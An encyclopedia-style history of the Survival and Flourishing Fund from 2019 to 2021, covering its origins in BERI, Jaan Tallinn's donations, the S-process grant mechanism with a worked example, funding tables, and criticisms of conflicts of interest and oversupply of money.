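# The Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2019 to 2021

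## How the fund grew out of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) helps wealthy donors who want to improve humanity's long-term prospects decide which organisations to support. It began in 2019 with about $2 million, and by 2021 it was directing nearly $20 million a year. Most of that money came from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype. For each round of grants, SFF invites a few advisers to rate the applications numerically, and a procedure called the S-process (short for "Simulation Process") turns their ratings into a list of recommended grants.

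The *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Six Month Report*, from CSER, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, describes existential risks as those that could lead to "civilizational collapse or human extinction". AI safety is work meant to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm, including technical research and work on laws and institutions. Effective altruism is a movement of people who use evidence and argument to look for ways to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. SFF has no formal tie to the movement, though news of the fund's first round was posted on the movement's online forum.

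A donor-advised fund is an account at a US public charity. The donor pays money in, takes the tax deduction immediately, and later recommends where the money should go. The charity owns the money in the meantime and makes the final decision, which is part of why SFF's documents use the word "recommendations" where a reader might expect "grants".

Tallinn was a founding engineer of Skype and the file-sharing program Kazaa, according to SCAI's short biography *Jaan TALLINN* (2023). He later co-founded CSER and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on dangers from powerful technologies. Fortune (2020) listed him as a prominent donor to the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, a donor to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, and an early backer of OpenAI. So he was funding this field, directly and through intermediaries, well before SFF existed.

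Andrew Critch, who set up SFF, says he earned a doctorate in algebraic geometry at UC Berkeley and spent a year as an algorithmic stock trader. He also helped found the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning, and worked as a research fellow at MIRI from 2015 to 2017. In 2017 he moved to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), an AI safety group at UC Berkeley, and started the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative.

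### Grant-making at BERI

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) is a US charity that does practical work for researchers who study existential risk. In a funding proposal, BERI (2017) gave its mission as improving civilisation's "long-term prospects for survival and flourishing", a phrase that reappears in SFF's name. BERI promised researchers administrative, logistical and technical support, but money only "occasionally".

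The case for such a body was that universities spend slowly. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making organisation, gave BERI $403,890 in 2017, mainly for its work with CHAI, and explained that academic institutions often find it hard to use money flexibly. BERI could hire a software developer or a research engineer for CHAI without going through the university. A few months earlier, the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-making fund within effective altruism, had given BERI $14,838 of the $50,000 Critch asked for. Its record of the grant, *March 2017* (2017), similarly argues that a nonprofit outside any one university can serve several groups and move faster.

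Accounts differ slightly on who started BERI. The Long-Term Future Fund named Critch alone as BERI's creator, and his Foresight Institute biography, *Andrew Critch*, likewise calls it "a nonprofit I founded". SFF's home page calls him a co-founder but names no one else.

BERI began making grants within the year. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, which Issa Rice compiled largely from BERI's own blog, dates the grants programme to September 2017, with first grants of $100,000 each to MIRI and FLI. In December 2017 Tallinn gave the programme about $5 million. In January 2018 BERI awarded CFAR $800,000 to help it buy a permanent venue, and soon afterwards another $100,000 for LessWrong 2.0, the rebuilt version of an online forum about reasoning and AI. MIRI's *January 2018 Newsletter* (2018) named BERI among the largest of the 341 donors to MIRI's 2017 fundraiser,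 which raised $2.5 million.

The grants on Rice's timeline, from September 2017 to March 2018, add up to $1,375,000. CFAR received $1 million of it, counting the money for LessWrong, MIRI received $200,000 and FLI $150,000. Critch had co-founded CFAR and worked at MIRI, and Tallinn had co-founded FLI. Only $25,000, for two academic meetings on AI, went to an organisation that neither man had helped to start or worked for. This partly reflects the state of the field, which had few organisations to fund, many of them built by the same people. Still, BERI's grant-making depended heavily on the judgement of people close to the recipients. BERI seems to have been aware of the problem. In January 2018 it incorporated a second body, the BERI Support Fund, to add oversight to its grants, though how the oversight would work is not clear from Rice's entry.

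BERI also funded individuals. It opened a first round of "Project Grants" for people whose work served its mission and who needed less supervision than a contractor. Tallinn's donations also paid for grants to individuals, including those awarded through a competition in autumn 2018.

### The hand-off of 2019

In the summer of 2019 BERI announced that it would stop handling most of this work. Milan Griffes posted the text of the notice on the Effective Altruism Forum on 27 August (Griffes (2019), in *[Link] BERI handing off Jaan Tallinn's grantmaking*). BERI planned to pass on its part in making grants from Tallinn's donations to 501(c)(3) organisations, the legal category that covers US charities. The work would go to "one or more other teams and/or processes" separate from BERI. Critch would oversee the transfer and would probably stay on as an independent adviser to Tallinn. BERI understood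 that Tallinn would keep funding work on existential risk through other grant-making bodies, unnamed in the notice.

BERI kept a smaller part of the grantmaking and would continue to run individual grants tied to its collaborations with particular research groups. It had not decided whether to ask Tallinn again to pay for open competitions like the one in 2018.

The passages that Griffes quoted give no reason for the change. A plausible one is that grant-making had outgrown its place in an organisation set up to do something else. BERI had described financial support as occasional in 2017, but was handling millions of dollars by the end of that year. Its later work fits this explanation. A general-support grant of $150,000 from Open Philanthropy was meant to help it establish new collaborations, and EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* describes a charity that gives university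 research groups free services and has been managed by Sawyer Bernath since 2020. However, this explanation is inferred from BERI's conduct, and BERI may have had other motives, such as a wish to separate its own fundraising from Tallinn's giving.

The successor appeared within two weeks. On 9 September Griffes commented on the post that SFF seemed to be running some of Tallinn's grants to organisations. SFF was separate from BERI, but Critch linked them. He had founded BERI and was overseeing its withdrawal, and SFF's home page credits him with establishing the new fund "with the support of Jaan Tallinn".

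### The founding grant and the "virtual fund"

SFF's first money came from Tallinn, who donated it to BERI. BERI's Organizational Grants Program then granted approximately $2 million to SFF, which holds its money in a donor-advised fund of the same name at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a public charity in California. This was BERI's last large grant of Tallinn's money before SFF replaced it as a distributor of his donations to organisations.

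SFF soon began making grants from the account. Its table of grants lists six for the third quarter of 2019, worth $880,000 in all, to CFAR, FLI, LessWrong 2.0, CSER, the careers advice group 80,000 Hours and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. BERI had already supported CFAR, FLI and LessWrong, so SFF shared some of BERI's recipients as well as its donor. Grants from the account in the following round came to another $920,000. By the first half of 2020 the grants credited to the account came to $2.45 million, more than the founding grant, so someone must have added money. It was probably Tallinn, because *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program*, which describes the fund's later programme of fast grants, says that his donations have financed the account.

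SFF calls itself a "virtual fund", meaning that it organises the submission and evaluation of applications "to help donors decide where to make donations". Donors can keep their money until the evaluation ends, then give it to the recommended charities themselves or ignore the advice. A conventional foundation instead collects money into an endowment before spending it.

A grant from late 2020 makes the difference visible. CHAI (2020) thanked SFF for donating $247,000 to BERI for the two groups' joint work. In SFF's own accounts, the source of that $247,000 is Jaan Tallinn. CHAI was thanking the adviser for the donor's gift, an easy mistake to make and one that anybody who adds up "SFF grants" is liable to repeat. (BERI, meanwhile, had gone from distributing Tallinn's money to applying for it.)

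The label doesn't fully fit the early years, because SFF also held money in an account and took part in its own rounds as a donor. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2019) lists Tallinn and SFF itself as the Funders, meaning the donors whose money the round allocated. A year later, the Funders were Tallinn, SFF and Jed McCaleb.

### The sister body for individuals

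SFF generally does not arrange grants to individuals. A second organisation with a similar mission and overlapping leadership does, but it generally does not arrange grants to US public charities. *Apply for Funding to do Speculative AI Safety Work*, a listing for applicants, repeats SFF's statement that the two work closely together but have "no formal relationship". The second organisation is a sponsored project of Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs, a charity that lends its legal status to projects without their own. Critch directs the project as a volunteer for about an hour a month.

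The name of SFF's sister organization has changed often enough to cause confusion. It appears as "Survival and Flourishing .Org", abbreviated SAF, in a version of an EA Forum entry from around August 2021, and as "Survival and Flourishing Projects", or SFP, in later versions. The web address adds to the confusion, because SFF published its first call for applications on the .org site that now belongs to the sister organization.

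SFF's records also disagree about which body made one of the grants. In the second half of 2020, $218,000 went to a programme for research scholars at the Future of Humanity Institute. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020) credits the grant to SFF, while the table on SFF's home page credits it to "SAF", the sister body. The money may have had to go through SAF because the recipient, the University of Oxford, is not a US charity. EA Forum's *Survival and Flourishing* describes a division of labour that is accurate enough for most purposes, with SFF funding existing charities and SAF making smaller grants to individuals.

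### The first call for applications

Oliver Habryka, who led the team that rebuilt LessWrong, announced SFF's first open round on the Effective Altruism Forum on 9 September 2019. That spring he had posted and defended the Long-Term Future Fund's decisions on a round of 21 grants worth $875,150 (Long-Term Future Fund, *April 2019*, 2019). In his announcement, *Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open until October 4th* (Habryka, 2019), he wrote that he was helping to disburse the round and that, as he understood it, SFF was taking over "a significant chunk" of BERI's grant-making. The plan was to give away between $1 million and $2 million, and the recommendations eventually came to about $2 million.

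Only charities could receive the money. Anyone else with a project had to belong to an existing charity, find one to sponsor them, or found a new one. Academics were unsure whether they qualified. A commenter, Denkenberger, pointed out that a US university is a 501(c)(3) charity, so a grant to a researcher there should raise no legal difficulty, though SFF might still not want to make one. Habryka guessed that it was possible but was "only 80% confident". On 1 October, three days before the deadline, another commenter, Raemon, reported asking Critch, who said it seemed fine.

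The fund was still informal enough that a person helping to hand out its money had to guess at a basic eligibility rule and learned the answer by word of mouth from Critch. Both men then served among the round's six Recommenders, whom SFF invites to evaluate applications. Three others, Alex Flint, Alex Zhu and Eric Rogstad, agreed to have their names published, and the sixth stayed anonymous.

### Who designed the S-process

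SFF used the S-process for its 2019 round, when the process was a spreadsheet that SFF described as still in development. SFF says on its home page that Critch "co-developed" the process, which implies at least one collaborator, whom SFF does not name. In his Foresight Institute biography, Critch writes that he "designed a utility-based system" for distributing donations using the assessments of a team of recommenders.

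SFF credits Habryka and Critch with co-designing the process and software for speculation grants, the fast grants it added at the turn of 2022. Tallinn's documented contribution to the fund's beginnings is his support and money.

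## How the S-process turned judgements into grants

The S-process divides a donor's money among charities by simulating what each of several advisers would do with a share of it. SFF's announcements explain the method in a paragraph or two. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who was one of the six Recommenders in the second half of 2021, wrote a much fuller account that December. He disagrees deeply with effective altruism and thought its assumptions shaped the round, so his account is not neutral. But he took part in every stage, and his description of the mechanics is consistent with what SFF has published.

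### A round from start to finish

Tallinn, with some input from the other Funders, picked people he thought would make good Recommenders and asked whether they wanted to take part. He then chose the final group using a few rules of thumb and some deliberate randomness. He wanted a variety of perspectives and a mix of new and returning members.

The Recommenders looked over the applications and declared their conflicts of interest. They voted on each conflict at the first meeting, and on any new ones that came up later. A recused Recommender could answer questions about an organisation but could not otherwise join the discussion or direct money to it. The group recused Mowshowitz from the Median Foundation and from Lightcone Infrastructure, the team behind LessWrong, where he often writes. Recusal hurts an applicant less than it would if Recommenders voted on grants, because any other Recommender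 can still fund the applicant. But Mowshowitz thought his absence had cost Lightcone a decent amount of money.

The first meeting also covered the goal, long-term survival and flourishing as the Funders understood it. Tallinn made himself available for questions. Recommenders still had to decide how much to rely on their own view of the world and how much to guess at Tallinn's. Mowshowitz thought the Funders wanted some of both.

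Each Recommender then made a first pass through the applications, estimating numerically how much good various amounts of money would do. They could ignore late applications. Some organisations got a closer look, usually from one person who spent few hours on it, and others got none. Recommenders often relied on what they already knew or had heard, which favoured applicants with friends in the field. Mowshowitz thought some six- and seven-figure grants were based on remarkably little.

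At the second and third meetings, and an optional one in between, the Recommenders voted on what to discuss, and the software showed where they disagreed. By 2023 the fund was using approval voting, which lets each person back as many topics as they like (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). Recommenders kept revising their numbers until a deadline late in the third meeting, and towards the end they focused on changes that might affect a grant.

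One of these discussions concerned the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which looks for practical ways to feed people after a nuclear war. A critic had told ALLFED that its estimate of the yearly chance of such a war was wrong, because it averaged a range of guesses and ignored that every peaceful year makes the high guesses less likely, but ALLFED had not changed it. Mowshowitz did his own calculation, found that the grant still looked good, and applied a moderate penalty. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists $979,000 for ALLFED, and Mowshowitz thought the dispute had probably cost ALLFED some money. ALLFED at first defended its estimate, then revised it after Mowshowitz spent several hours on the phone with its founder.

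### How the arithmetic works

A Recommender describes each organisation with a marginal value function, a curve that gives the good done by the next dollar when the organisation already has a certain amount. In 2021 three numbers fixed the curve:

- the value of the first dollar
- the last useful dollar, beyond which more money would do no good
- the curvature of the line between those two points

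Marginal value fell in a straight line as funding increased, unless the Recommender changed the curvature. With a straight line, an organisation whose first dollar is worth *v* and which has no use for more than *L* dollars has a marginal value of *v* × (1 − *x*/*L*) once it has received *x* dollars.

The list of applicants also included an imaginary organisation called "hold". Money that a Recommender gave to "hold" went back to the Funders for future rounds. A Recommender who thought little of the applicants could give "hold" a high value, and would stop funding charities once there were none they valued more highly.

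The software calculates the grants by simulating the Recommenders taking turns. On each turn, a Recommender gives $1,000 to the organisation with the highest marginal value on that Recommender's own curves, counting everything the organisation has already received from anyone. That organisation's marginal value then falls, and the next Recommender takes a turn.

The Funders filled in similar curves for the Recommenders to show how much they valued deferring to each one. These curves determined how much money each Recommender could allocate. In the second half of 2021, the most influential Recommender directed about twice as much as the least influential, or three times as much if money sent to hold is included. Recommenders therefore needed numbers that made sense for both large and small budgets.

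In a simple example, two Recommenders, R1 and R2, each have $60,000 to divide among charities A, B and C, and all their curves are straight lines.

| Charity | R1: first dollar, last useful dollar | R2: first dollar, last useful dollar | Grant by taking turns | Grant by averaging the curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, $200,000 | 10, $100,000 | about $70,000 | about $94,000 |
| B | 5, $200,000 | 0 | nothing | nothing |
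| C | 0 | 8, $100,000 | about $50,000 | about $26,000 |

Both Recommenders start by giving to A. Once each has given it $10,000, A's marginal value to R2 has dropped from 10 to 8, the same as C's first dollar. R2 then switches to C and stays there, because R1's gifts keep lowering A's value to R2. R1's curve for A falls half as fast. After A has received $70,000, its marginal value to R1 is still 6.5, which is higher than B's 5, so R1 never gives to B.

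The last column averages the two sets of curves and spends the same $120,000 wherever the average is highest. C gets nearly twice as much when the Recommenders take turns as it does under averaging, even though R1 thinks it worthless, because R1's numbers govern only R1's half of the money. One enthusiastic Recommender with a budget can therefore be enough to fund a charity. But B also has a supporter and gets nothing, so it also matters how high a charity ranks on its supporter's list and who else is paying for the charities above it.

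This was deliberate. In its first announcement, the fund explained that the system generally favours grants that at least one Recommender is excited about over grants that all of them are excited about, and warned that the results did not represent the group's average opinion. The fund gave no reasons for this choice in the announcement, but there are good ones.

One problem with averaging is that different people's numbers have no common scale. If R2 multiplied every value by ten, R2's preferences would keep the same order and taking turns would produce the same grants, but averaging would raise C's grant from about $26,000 to about $52,000. Every Recommender would then have a reason to write large numbers. Averaging would also hurt charities that few Recommenders had looked at, if those who had not read an application left it at zero. Recommenders had so little time for research that this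 could have ruined many applicants' chances.

Taking turns creates a different temptation, which is to understate the value of an organisation that someone else will fund. Suppose R1 pretends that A is worthless. R1's $60,000 now goes to B, while R2 gives A about $38,000 and C about $22,000. By R1's true values, this is about 3 per cent better than the honest outcome, because R2 has paid for A and R1 can fund B instead. Mowshowitz saw the same temptation in the real round, where several people would agree that an organisation deserved money, and whoever paid for it had less left for their other favourites.

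He decided to trust the process and enter his real views as far as he could, and he believed the others did the same. A Recommender who gamed the system too openly also risked getting a smaller budget and not being invited back. Given his colleagues' assumptions, he had "nothing but praise" for them. His praise carries some weight because he was a critic, but one group's good conduct is weak evidence of how the next will behave.

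### The app and the veto

The method changed little between 2019 and 2021, but the tools improved. In late 2020 the Survival and Flourishing Fund was still using a spreadsheet but had renamed the curves from "marginal utility functions" to "marginal value functions". An app first appears in the fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021).

The rules about dissent changed more. In the first round any Recommender could veto the group's public endorsement of a grant, and this rule was still in force in the first half of 2021. A Funder could still make a vetoed grant, but SFF would leave it off the published list of recommendations, so the list omitted the grants that had drawn the strongest objections. Vetoed grants from SFF's own account would still appear on its home page.

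The Recommenders in the second half of 2021 unanimously gave up this veto power. Mowshowitz would have felt obliged to veto one grant, and two more if they had gone through, because other people would read an unused veto as approval. Giving up the veto let SFF publish the grants without any Recommender seeming to approve all of them. For the first half of 2022, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2022) put an asterisk beside any grant that a Recommender wished to disown publicly. Only one grant, $100,000 for the Earth Law Center, had an asterisk.

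### Asking for more

Mowshowitz listed ten things that would help an applicant get money, whether or not he approved of them. The second was "Ask for lots of money." Suppose that a Recommender's budget runs out when marginal values have fallen to 5, and that a charity's marginal value falls in a straight line from 10 for the first dollar to zero at the last dollar it can use. The charity then receives half of what it can use, which is $50,000 if it can use $100,000 and $500,000 if it can use $1 million. Doubling the amount it can use doubles the grant, but doubling the value of the first dollar, from 10 to 20, raises the grant by only half. A charity can therefore gain more by convincing a Recommender that it has room for more money than by convincing them that its work is more valuable.

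Recommenders could correct for this, but only awkwardly. Someone who thought a charity needed exactly $200,000 could bend the curve so that value stayed high almost to that point and then collapsed. Mowshowitz considered this a hack, and rather dishonest if one takes the inputs seriously. The alternative was to enter $400,000 as the last useful dollar and let the straight line bring the grant down, which tended to overshoot. He believed the group had not fully adjusted for the problem. The Topos Institute, whose mathematicians he was excited to fund, received $450,000. He later wished he had given it more, and blamed the default curve and the institute's reasonable request.

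Taking turns strengthens the effect, because the Recommender with the highest estimate of how much a charity can use keeps giving after the others have stopped. Mowshowitz noticed this with ALLFED, where the highest estimate determined the size of the grant.

According to Mowshowitz, any one Recommender with the whole budget would have returned a substantial part of it, but together they had enough favourites to spend nearly all of it. Most applicants therefore faced something close to a pass-or-fail test, and the size of the grant depended heavily on how much they could claim to use. He worried that charities would expand past the point where they could do good work, then spend everything to justify the next request. The Recommenders told a few recipients that there was no hurry to spend the money, though he had no idea whether this would help.

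The curves also fit real needs poorly. A charity might have excellent uses for its first $200,000 and only vague plans for the next $200,000, so its curve should have a step down in the middle. When Mowshowitz wrote, SFF was planning to let Recommenders enter any curve that never rises, and later versions of the app allow this. Such curves can include steps, but they can't describe a project that achieves nothing until it has $300,000, because the marginal value of money to that project rises before it falls.

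Better curves also won't help if Recommenders are reluctant to use them. Mowshowitz thought that honest estimates of impact would put some charities tens or hundreds of times above others. Nobody entered numbers that far apart, and he thought most of the values were little more than a ranking.

### Grants that someone thinks are harmful

In the worked example, R1 gives C a zero. R1 might think C is a bit useless or think it is dangerous, and C gets its $50,000 either way. If R1 could enter −4 and the software averaged the curves, C would get nothing. Philosophers call the general problem the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several people can act alone, the most optimistic person decides, and that person may well be the one who is mistaken.

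Mowshowitz's example was the AI Objectives Institute. The announcement lists $485,000 for it from Tallinn, with the Foresight Institute as the receiving charity. It was the only funded organisation he considered actively harmful, and the one whose endorsement he would have vetoed. He accepted that it did some worthwhile research on getting AI systems to do what people want, but he believed it meant to bring AI under "democratic control" and then use it to impose a political agenda. He objected to anyone doing that, and also to this particular agenda. Some other Recommenders had a milder worry, that people would come to associate AI safety with one side in politics.

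A co-founder of the institute replied publicly that it was trying hard to avoid a political agenda and wanted advice from people with different politics. The co-founder partly blamed the institute's early writing, which had argued that some bad results of markets come from goals that markets leave out. Readers could take this as a call to dismantle capitalism. The co-founder wrote that the institute thought attempts to correct markets could also go badly wrong, and that it hoped to reduce both kinds of failure. Mowshowitz was willing to talk, but answered that if the institute had no political agenda, its communications seemed highly misleading.

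The process gave Mowshowitz no way to enter his objection to funding the institute as a number. He could try to persuade the Recommenders who wanted to fund it. He could also have cut the grant indirectly, by entering falsely low values for other charities that its supporters liked, so that they spent more of their money there. In the worked example, C loses more than half of its grant when R1 pretends that A is worthless. Mowshowitz found such tactics especially tempting when a colleague was considering a grant that Mowshowitz thought harmful.

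Persuasion worked in other cases. Several organisations that people had at first meant to fund received no funding after colleagues called them harmful. Mowshowitz at first thought that Ought, which was building AI tools to help researchers, would do more harm than good, but he stopped opposing it after hearing the other side. But a question he asked about the EA Infrastructure Fund, which gives grants to build up effective altruism, clarified another Recommender's thinking and led to a larger grant than he thought wise. For extreme cases, the group had what he called "the ultimatum", but never used it, and he was unsure that it would have had any force. Tallinn has since described doubt about whether a project does good or harm as a recurring topic in SFF's debates.

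The Funders could also adjust the final amounts, talk to Recommenders outside the process, and make grants that the process had not endorsed. Tallinn was therefore free to refuse the institute's grant, which weakens the charge that one enthusiast can force a harmful grant through. But this leaves the decision with a donor who set up the process to draw on other people's judgement, and who would have to overrule one adviser on the word of another.

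Mowshowitz proposed that Recommenders enter negative numbers for grants they thought harmful, and that the software show these prominently to everyone else. Each colleague could then decide how much weight to give the warning, and say whether they had changed their own mind or were deferring to someone else. This looks like an easy improvement. Counting the negative numbers in the arithmetic would be a much bigger change, because one determined opponent could then block a grant, and SFF had designed the process so that one supporter would be enough to secure it.

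He also suggested that the software first fund the organisations that most Recommenders would fund if they controlled the whole budget, then divide up the remaining money. In the worked example, A would get a grant from common money, and if that grant was large enough, R1 would gain nothing by pretending to dislike A. His other main suggestion was to hire people to investigate every applicant before the Recommenders started work, which would do more to address their lack of knowledge than any change to the formula.

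SFF later added a simulated adviser whose curves are the average of everyone else's. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) calls it the "synthetic mean Recommender". It accounted for $1.69 million of the $19.01 million recommended that year. Its largest recommendation, $119,000, went to the AI Objectives Institute. Mowshowitz was a Recommender again in that round, on a separate track that gave the institute no money.

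## Who paid and who received, round by round

In five rounds between late 2019 and late 2021, SFF recommended grants worth $26.8 million. Tallinn was the intended source of $23.1 million, or 86 per cent. The table gives each Funder's part in thousands of dollars.

| Round | Tallinn | SFF's own account | Jed McCaleb | Casey and Family Foundation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019-Q4 | 1,090 | 920 | – | – | 2,010 |
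| 2020-H1 | 920 | 650 | 250 | – | 1,820 |
| 2020-H2 | 2,705 | 650 | 250 | – | 3,605 |
| 2021-H1 | 9,513 | – | 243 | – | 9,756 |
| 2021-H2 | 8,859 | – | 250 | 500 | 9,609 |

These are sums of SFF's published lists. The figures for the first half of 2020 come from the table on SFF's home page. They are recommendations, not confirmed payments. When SFF announced the 2019-Q4 recommendations, it warned that some grants might fall through if the Funders found them too slow or difficult to complete, and that it might add others later.

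Payments could also be made in a later year than the recommendation. *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview* lists $1.9 million in gifts to four organisations that pass money on, including the Long-Term Future Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund. In its two lists for 2021, SFF recommended that he give $2.8 million to those two funds alone, so he probably paid some of it in 2022.

Jed McCaleb became a Funder in the first half of 2020. He is a programmer who founded Mt. Gox, an early bitcoin exchange, and became very rich by co-founding the cryptocurrency ventures Ripple and Stellar. Nine of his first ten grants went to organisations that Tallinn was supporting in the same round. McCaleb gave about $250,000 each time, which looks like a fixed budget. Tallinn's contribution grew almost tenfold, so McCaleb's share of the total fell from 14 per cent to under 3 per cent.

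The Casey and Family Foundation joined in the second half of 2021 and gave its entire $500,000 to Lightcone. It is probably the Boston private foundation of that name, which dates from 2010 and has no formal mission statement, according to Grantable's *The Casey & Family Foundation*. McCaleb's $250,000 in that round all went to CHAI's collaboration with BERI. Tallinn also supported both groups. The smaller Funders may have chosen these groups specifically, or the three may have split the total so as to make fewer payments.

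SFF has since grown much larger. It expects to distribute $63.64 million in its 2026 main round, with Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz as a second Funder.

### Why the total jumped in 2021

Tallinn's total giving grew about as fast as his giving through SFF. *Jaan Tallinn's 2020 Philanthropy Overview* reports that he made $4.3 million of grants in 2020, mostly through SFF. In 2021 he made $22 million of grants.

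Much of the increase follows from a public commitment that Tallinn made for the years 2020 to 2024 in *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge*. For 2021, he had to give at least 20,000 times the year's lowest price of ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. That price was $718.11, so the minimum was $14.4 million. In 2020 he had given about twice that year's minimum of roughly $2 million, so giving only the 2021 minimum would still have more than tripled his donations.

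The price of ether therefore explains a large part of the jump, but not the $7.6 million that Tallinn gave beyond his minimum. Rising prices alone don't make a donor give more. McCaleb's wealth also came from cryptocurrency, but his contribution to SFF did not change. Tallinn differed in having a public rule that raised his minimum when the price of ether rose.

Tallinn's priorities were fairly broad. In 2021 a reader asked him whether he had lost interest in the Longevity Research Institute, which had received $300,000 in the last quarter of 2019, more than any other recipient. Tallinn answered that he had always ranked longer human lives below the survival of civilisation, but that both were very important and did not compete much for talent. He believed the institute had simply not applied again.

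Over the five rounds, SFF's advisers also backed work outside his priorities, including the Earth Law Center, the Center for Election Science and a foundation working on cryonics, the preservation of bodies at low temperature in the hope of reviving them. They also recommended $30,000 to Johns Hopkins University for Milan Griffes, who had publicised BERI's withdrawal from grant-making, to study for a master's degree in mental health.

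### How much went to AI safety

SFF does not label its grants by cause, so any figure for AI safety depends on which grants are counted. The narrow count below includes the full amount of every grant to a recipient that works mainly on AI, whether through technical research, governance, forecasting, or training and bringing together people in the field. The wider count adds four recipients that do or fund a good deal of AI work alongside other things: LessWrong, Lightcone, the Long-Term Future Fund, and the Center on Long-Term Risk, which tries to prevent suffering on a vast scale.

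| Round | Narrow count | Share of round | Wider count | Share of round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019-Q4 | $630,000 | 31% | $630,000 | 31% |
| 2020-H1 | $560,000 | 31% | $990,000 | 54% |
| 2020-H2 | $1,748,000 | 48% | $1,748,000 | 48% |
| 2021-H1 | $2,774,000 | 28% | $4,504,000 | 46% |
| 2021-H2 | $2,813,000 | 29% | $6,328,000 | 66% |

AI safety funding grew from $2.3 million in 2020 to $5.6 million in 2021 on the narrow count, and from $2.7 million to $10.8 million on the wider one. Its share of total funding fell from 43 to 29 per cent on the narrow count but rose from 50 to 56 per cent on the wider one.

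Even that rise depends on leaving out the Future of Life Institute, which works on AI as well as nuclear and biological dangers. SFF recommended $510,000 for it in 2020 and nothing in 2021. Including it in the wider count lifts the 2020 share to 60 per cent and turns the rise into a fall.

The Topos Institute, which the narrow count includes, is also a borderline case. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Zvi's Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)* that its mathematicians did not worry about highly capable AI in quite the way Tallinn did.

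The largest grants on the narrow count were:

- $1,000,000 for the research group of David Krueger, an AI safety researcher at Cambridge (2021-H1)
- $898,000 for Andrew Critch's work at CHAI (2021-H1)
- $779,000 for CHAI itself (2020-H2)
- $591,000 for the Centre for the Governance of AI, which studies how governments and companies should handle the technology (2021-H2)
- $543,000 for MIRI, which works on the mathematical theory of safe AI (2020-H2)
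- $542,000 for Ought, the developer of AI research tools (2021-H2)

All six were for general support, so the recipients could spend the money on whatever they thought best. SFF occasionally funded specific work. In early 2021 it announced $253,000 for Robert Trager and Joslyn Barnhart's work on AI governance, although its home page now lists the Centre for the Governance of AI as the recipient of the same sum.

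Five grants in 2021 were larger than Krueger's, and none went to an organisation that worked mainly on AI. The Long-Term Future Fund, the Center on Long-Term Risk, CFAR, LessWrong and Alpenglow each got more than $1 million in a single round. Alpenglow, a British group that advises policymakers on extreme risks, later became the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. It received another $885,000 in the second half of the year. Mowshowitz accepted that Alpenglow was gaining useful access to people in power, but thought SFF had paid more than its fair share.

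### Grants to people close to the process

Some of the biggest sums went to organisations whose leaders were advising the fund. Oliver Habryka was a Recommender in both rounds of 2021, when LessWrong received $1,055,000 and then Lightcone, the team behind it, received $880,000. Katja Grace, who founded the forecasting group AI Impacts, was a Recommender in the first round, when AI Impacts received $303,000. The $898,000 grant to Critch, who had set up SFF and helped design its procedure, was made in the same round. He was not among the four Recommenders who agreed to be named, but two others stayed anonymous. The grants to LessWrong, AI Impacts and Critch made up 23 per cent of the round's total.

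At least in late 2021, SFF's recusal rule barred Recommenders from directing money to their own organisations or arguing for them. But their fellow Recommenders still knew who they were, and the process already favoured applicants with friends in the field.

Recused Recommenders can also benefit their own organisations indirectly. If a recused Recommender funds charities that the others also like, the others have more money left over, and some of it may go to the recused person's organisation. This could happen without anybody intending it, and there is no sign that anyone used it deliberately.

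The grant history is some evidence against favouritism. In the first half of 2020, LessWrong received 24 per cent of the money and AI Impacts 3 per cent. A year later, when Habryka and Grace were both Recommenders, LessWrong received 11 per cent and AI Impacts still 3 per cent. Both grants grew because the round was five times as large. It is unclear who advised in early 2020, which weakens the comparison.

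SFF does not publish which Recommender directed which grant, and the Funders could adjust the amounts at the end. In late 2020, according to SFF, only two of the six Recommenders agreed to be named, so readers could not check the other four for conflicts of interest. Recommenders are free to release their own numbers, but outsiders would need all six sets to reconstruct the full round.

### Too much money?

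Mowshowitz came away from the round in the second half of 2021 convinced that it had more money than it could use well. He thought that donors who gave only to existing charities of a familiar type had too few good ones to fund, although a donor with enough money could still buy whole companies and run them for the public good. He attributed the surplus mainly to the fortunes that people in and around effective altruism had made from cryptocurrency.

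He looked for more applicants himself and brought in Emergent Ventures India, which makes grants to talented individuals. It received $115,000. He also asked the economist Robin Hanson about prediction markets, where people bet on future events, but found no project ready to start. He suspected that other good organisations had not applied because they did not need the money.

Tallinn lent this some support in April 2022, when he wrote that the S-process alone could not handle the amount he was likely to owe if the price of ether held. But SFF had told applicants to expect $8 million to $12 million, and it recommended $9.6 million, in the lower half of that range. The surplus also did not last. Tallinn described SFF's funds as "ridiculously contested" in *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview*.

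One reader replied that effective altruists should plan for being far richer in future. Recommenders could then treat "hold", the option of returning money to the Funders, as a real decision to invest, and would feel less pressure to fund weaker grants this year. The same reader worried that institutions with large endowments can keep going long after they have stopped doing anything useful.

Mowshowitz also complained that most of the money had gone to organisations with effective altruism's name on their applications, among which he counted Lightcone. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's list of grants supports this. Grants through charities with "effective altruism" in their names total $4.81 million, almost exactly half the round, and including Lightcone raises the share to 59 per cent. But some of these charities only received the money on behalf of projects, such as Alpenglow, that used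 their legal status. The Long-Term Future Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund, the two funds that effective altruists run to make further grants, account for 22 per cent of the round.

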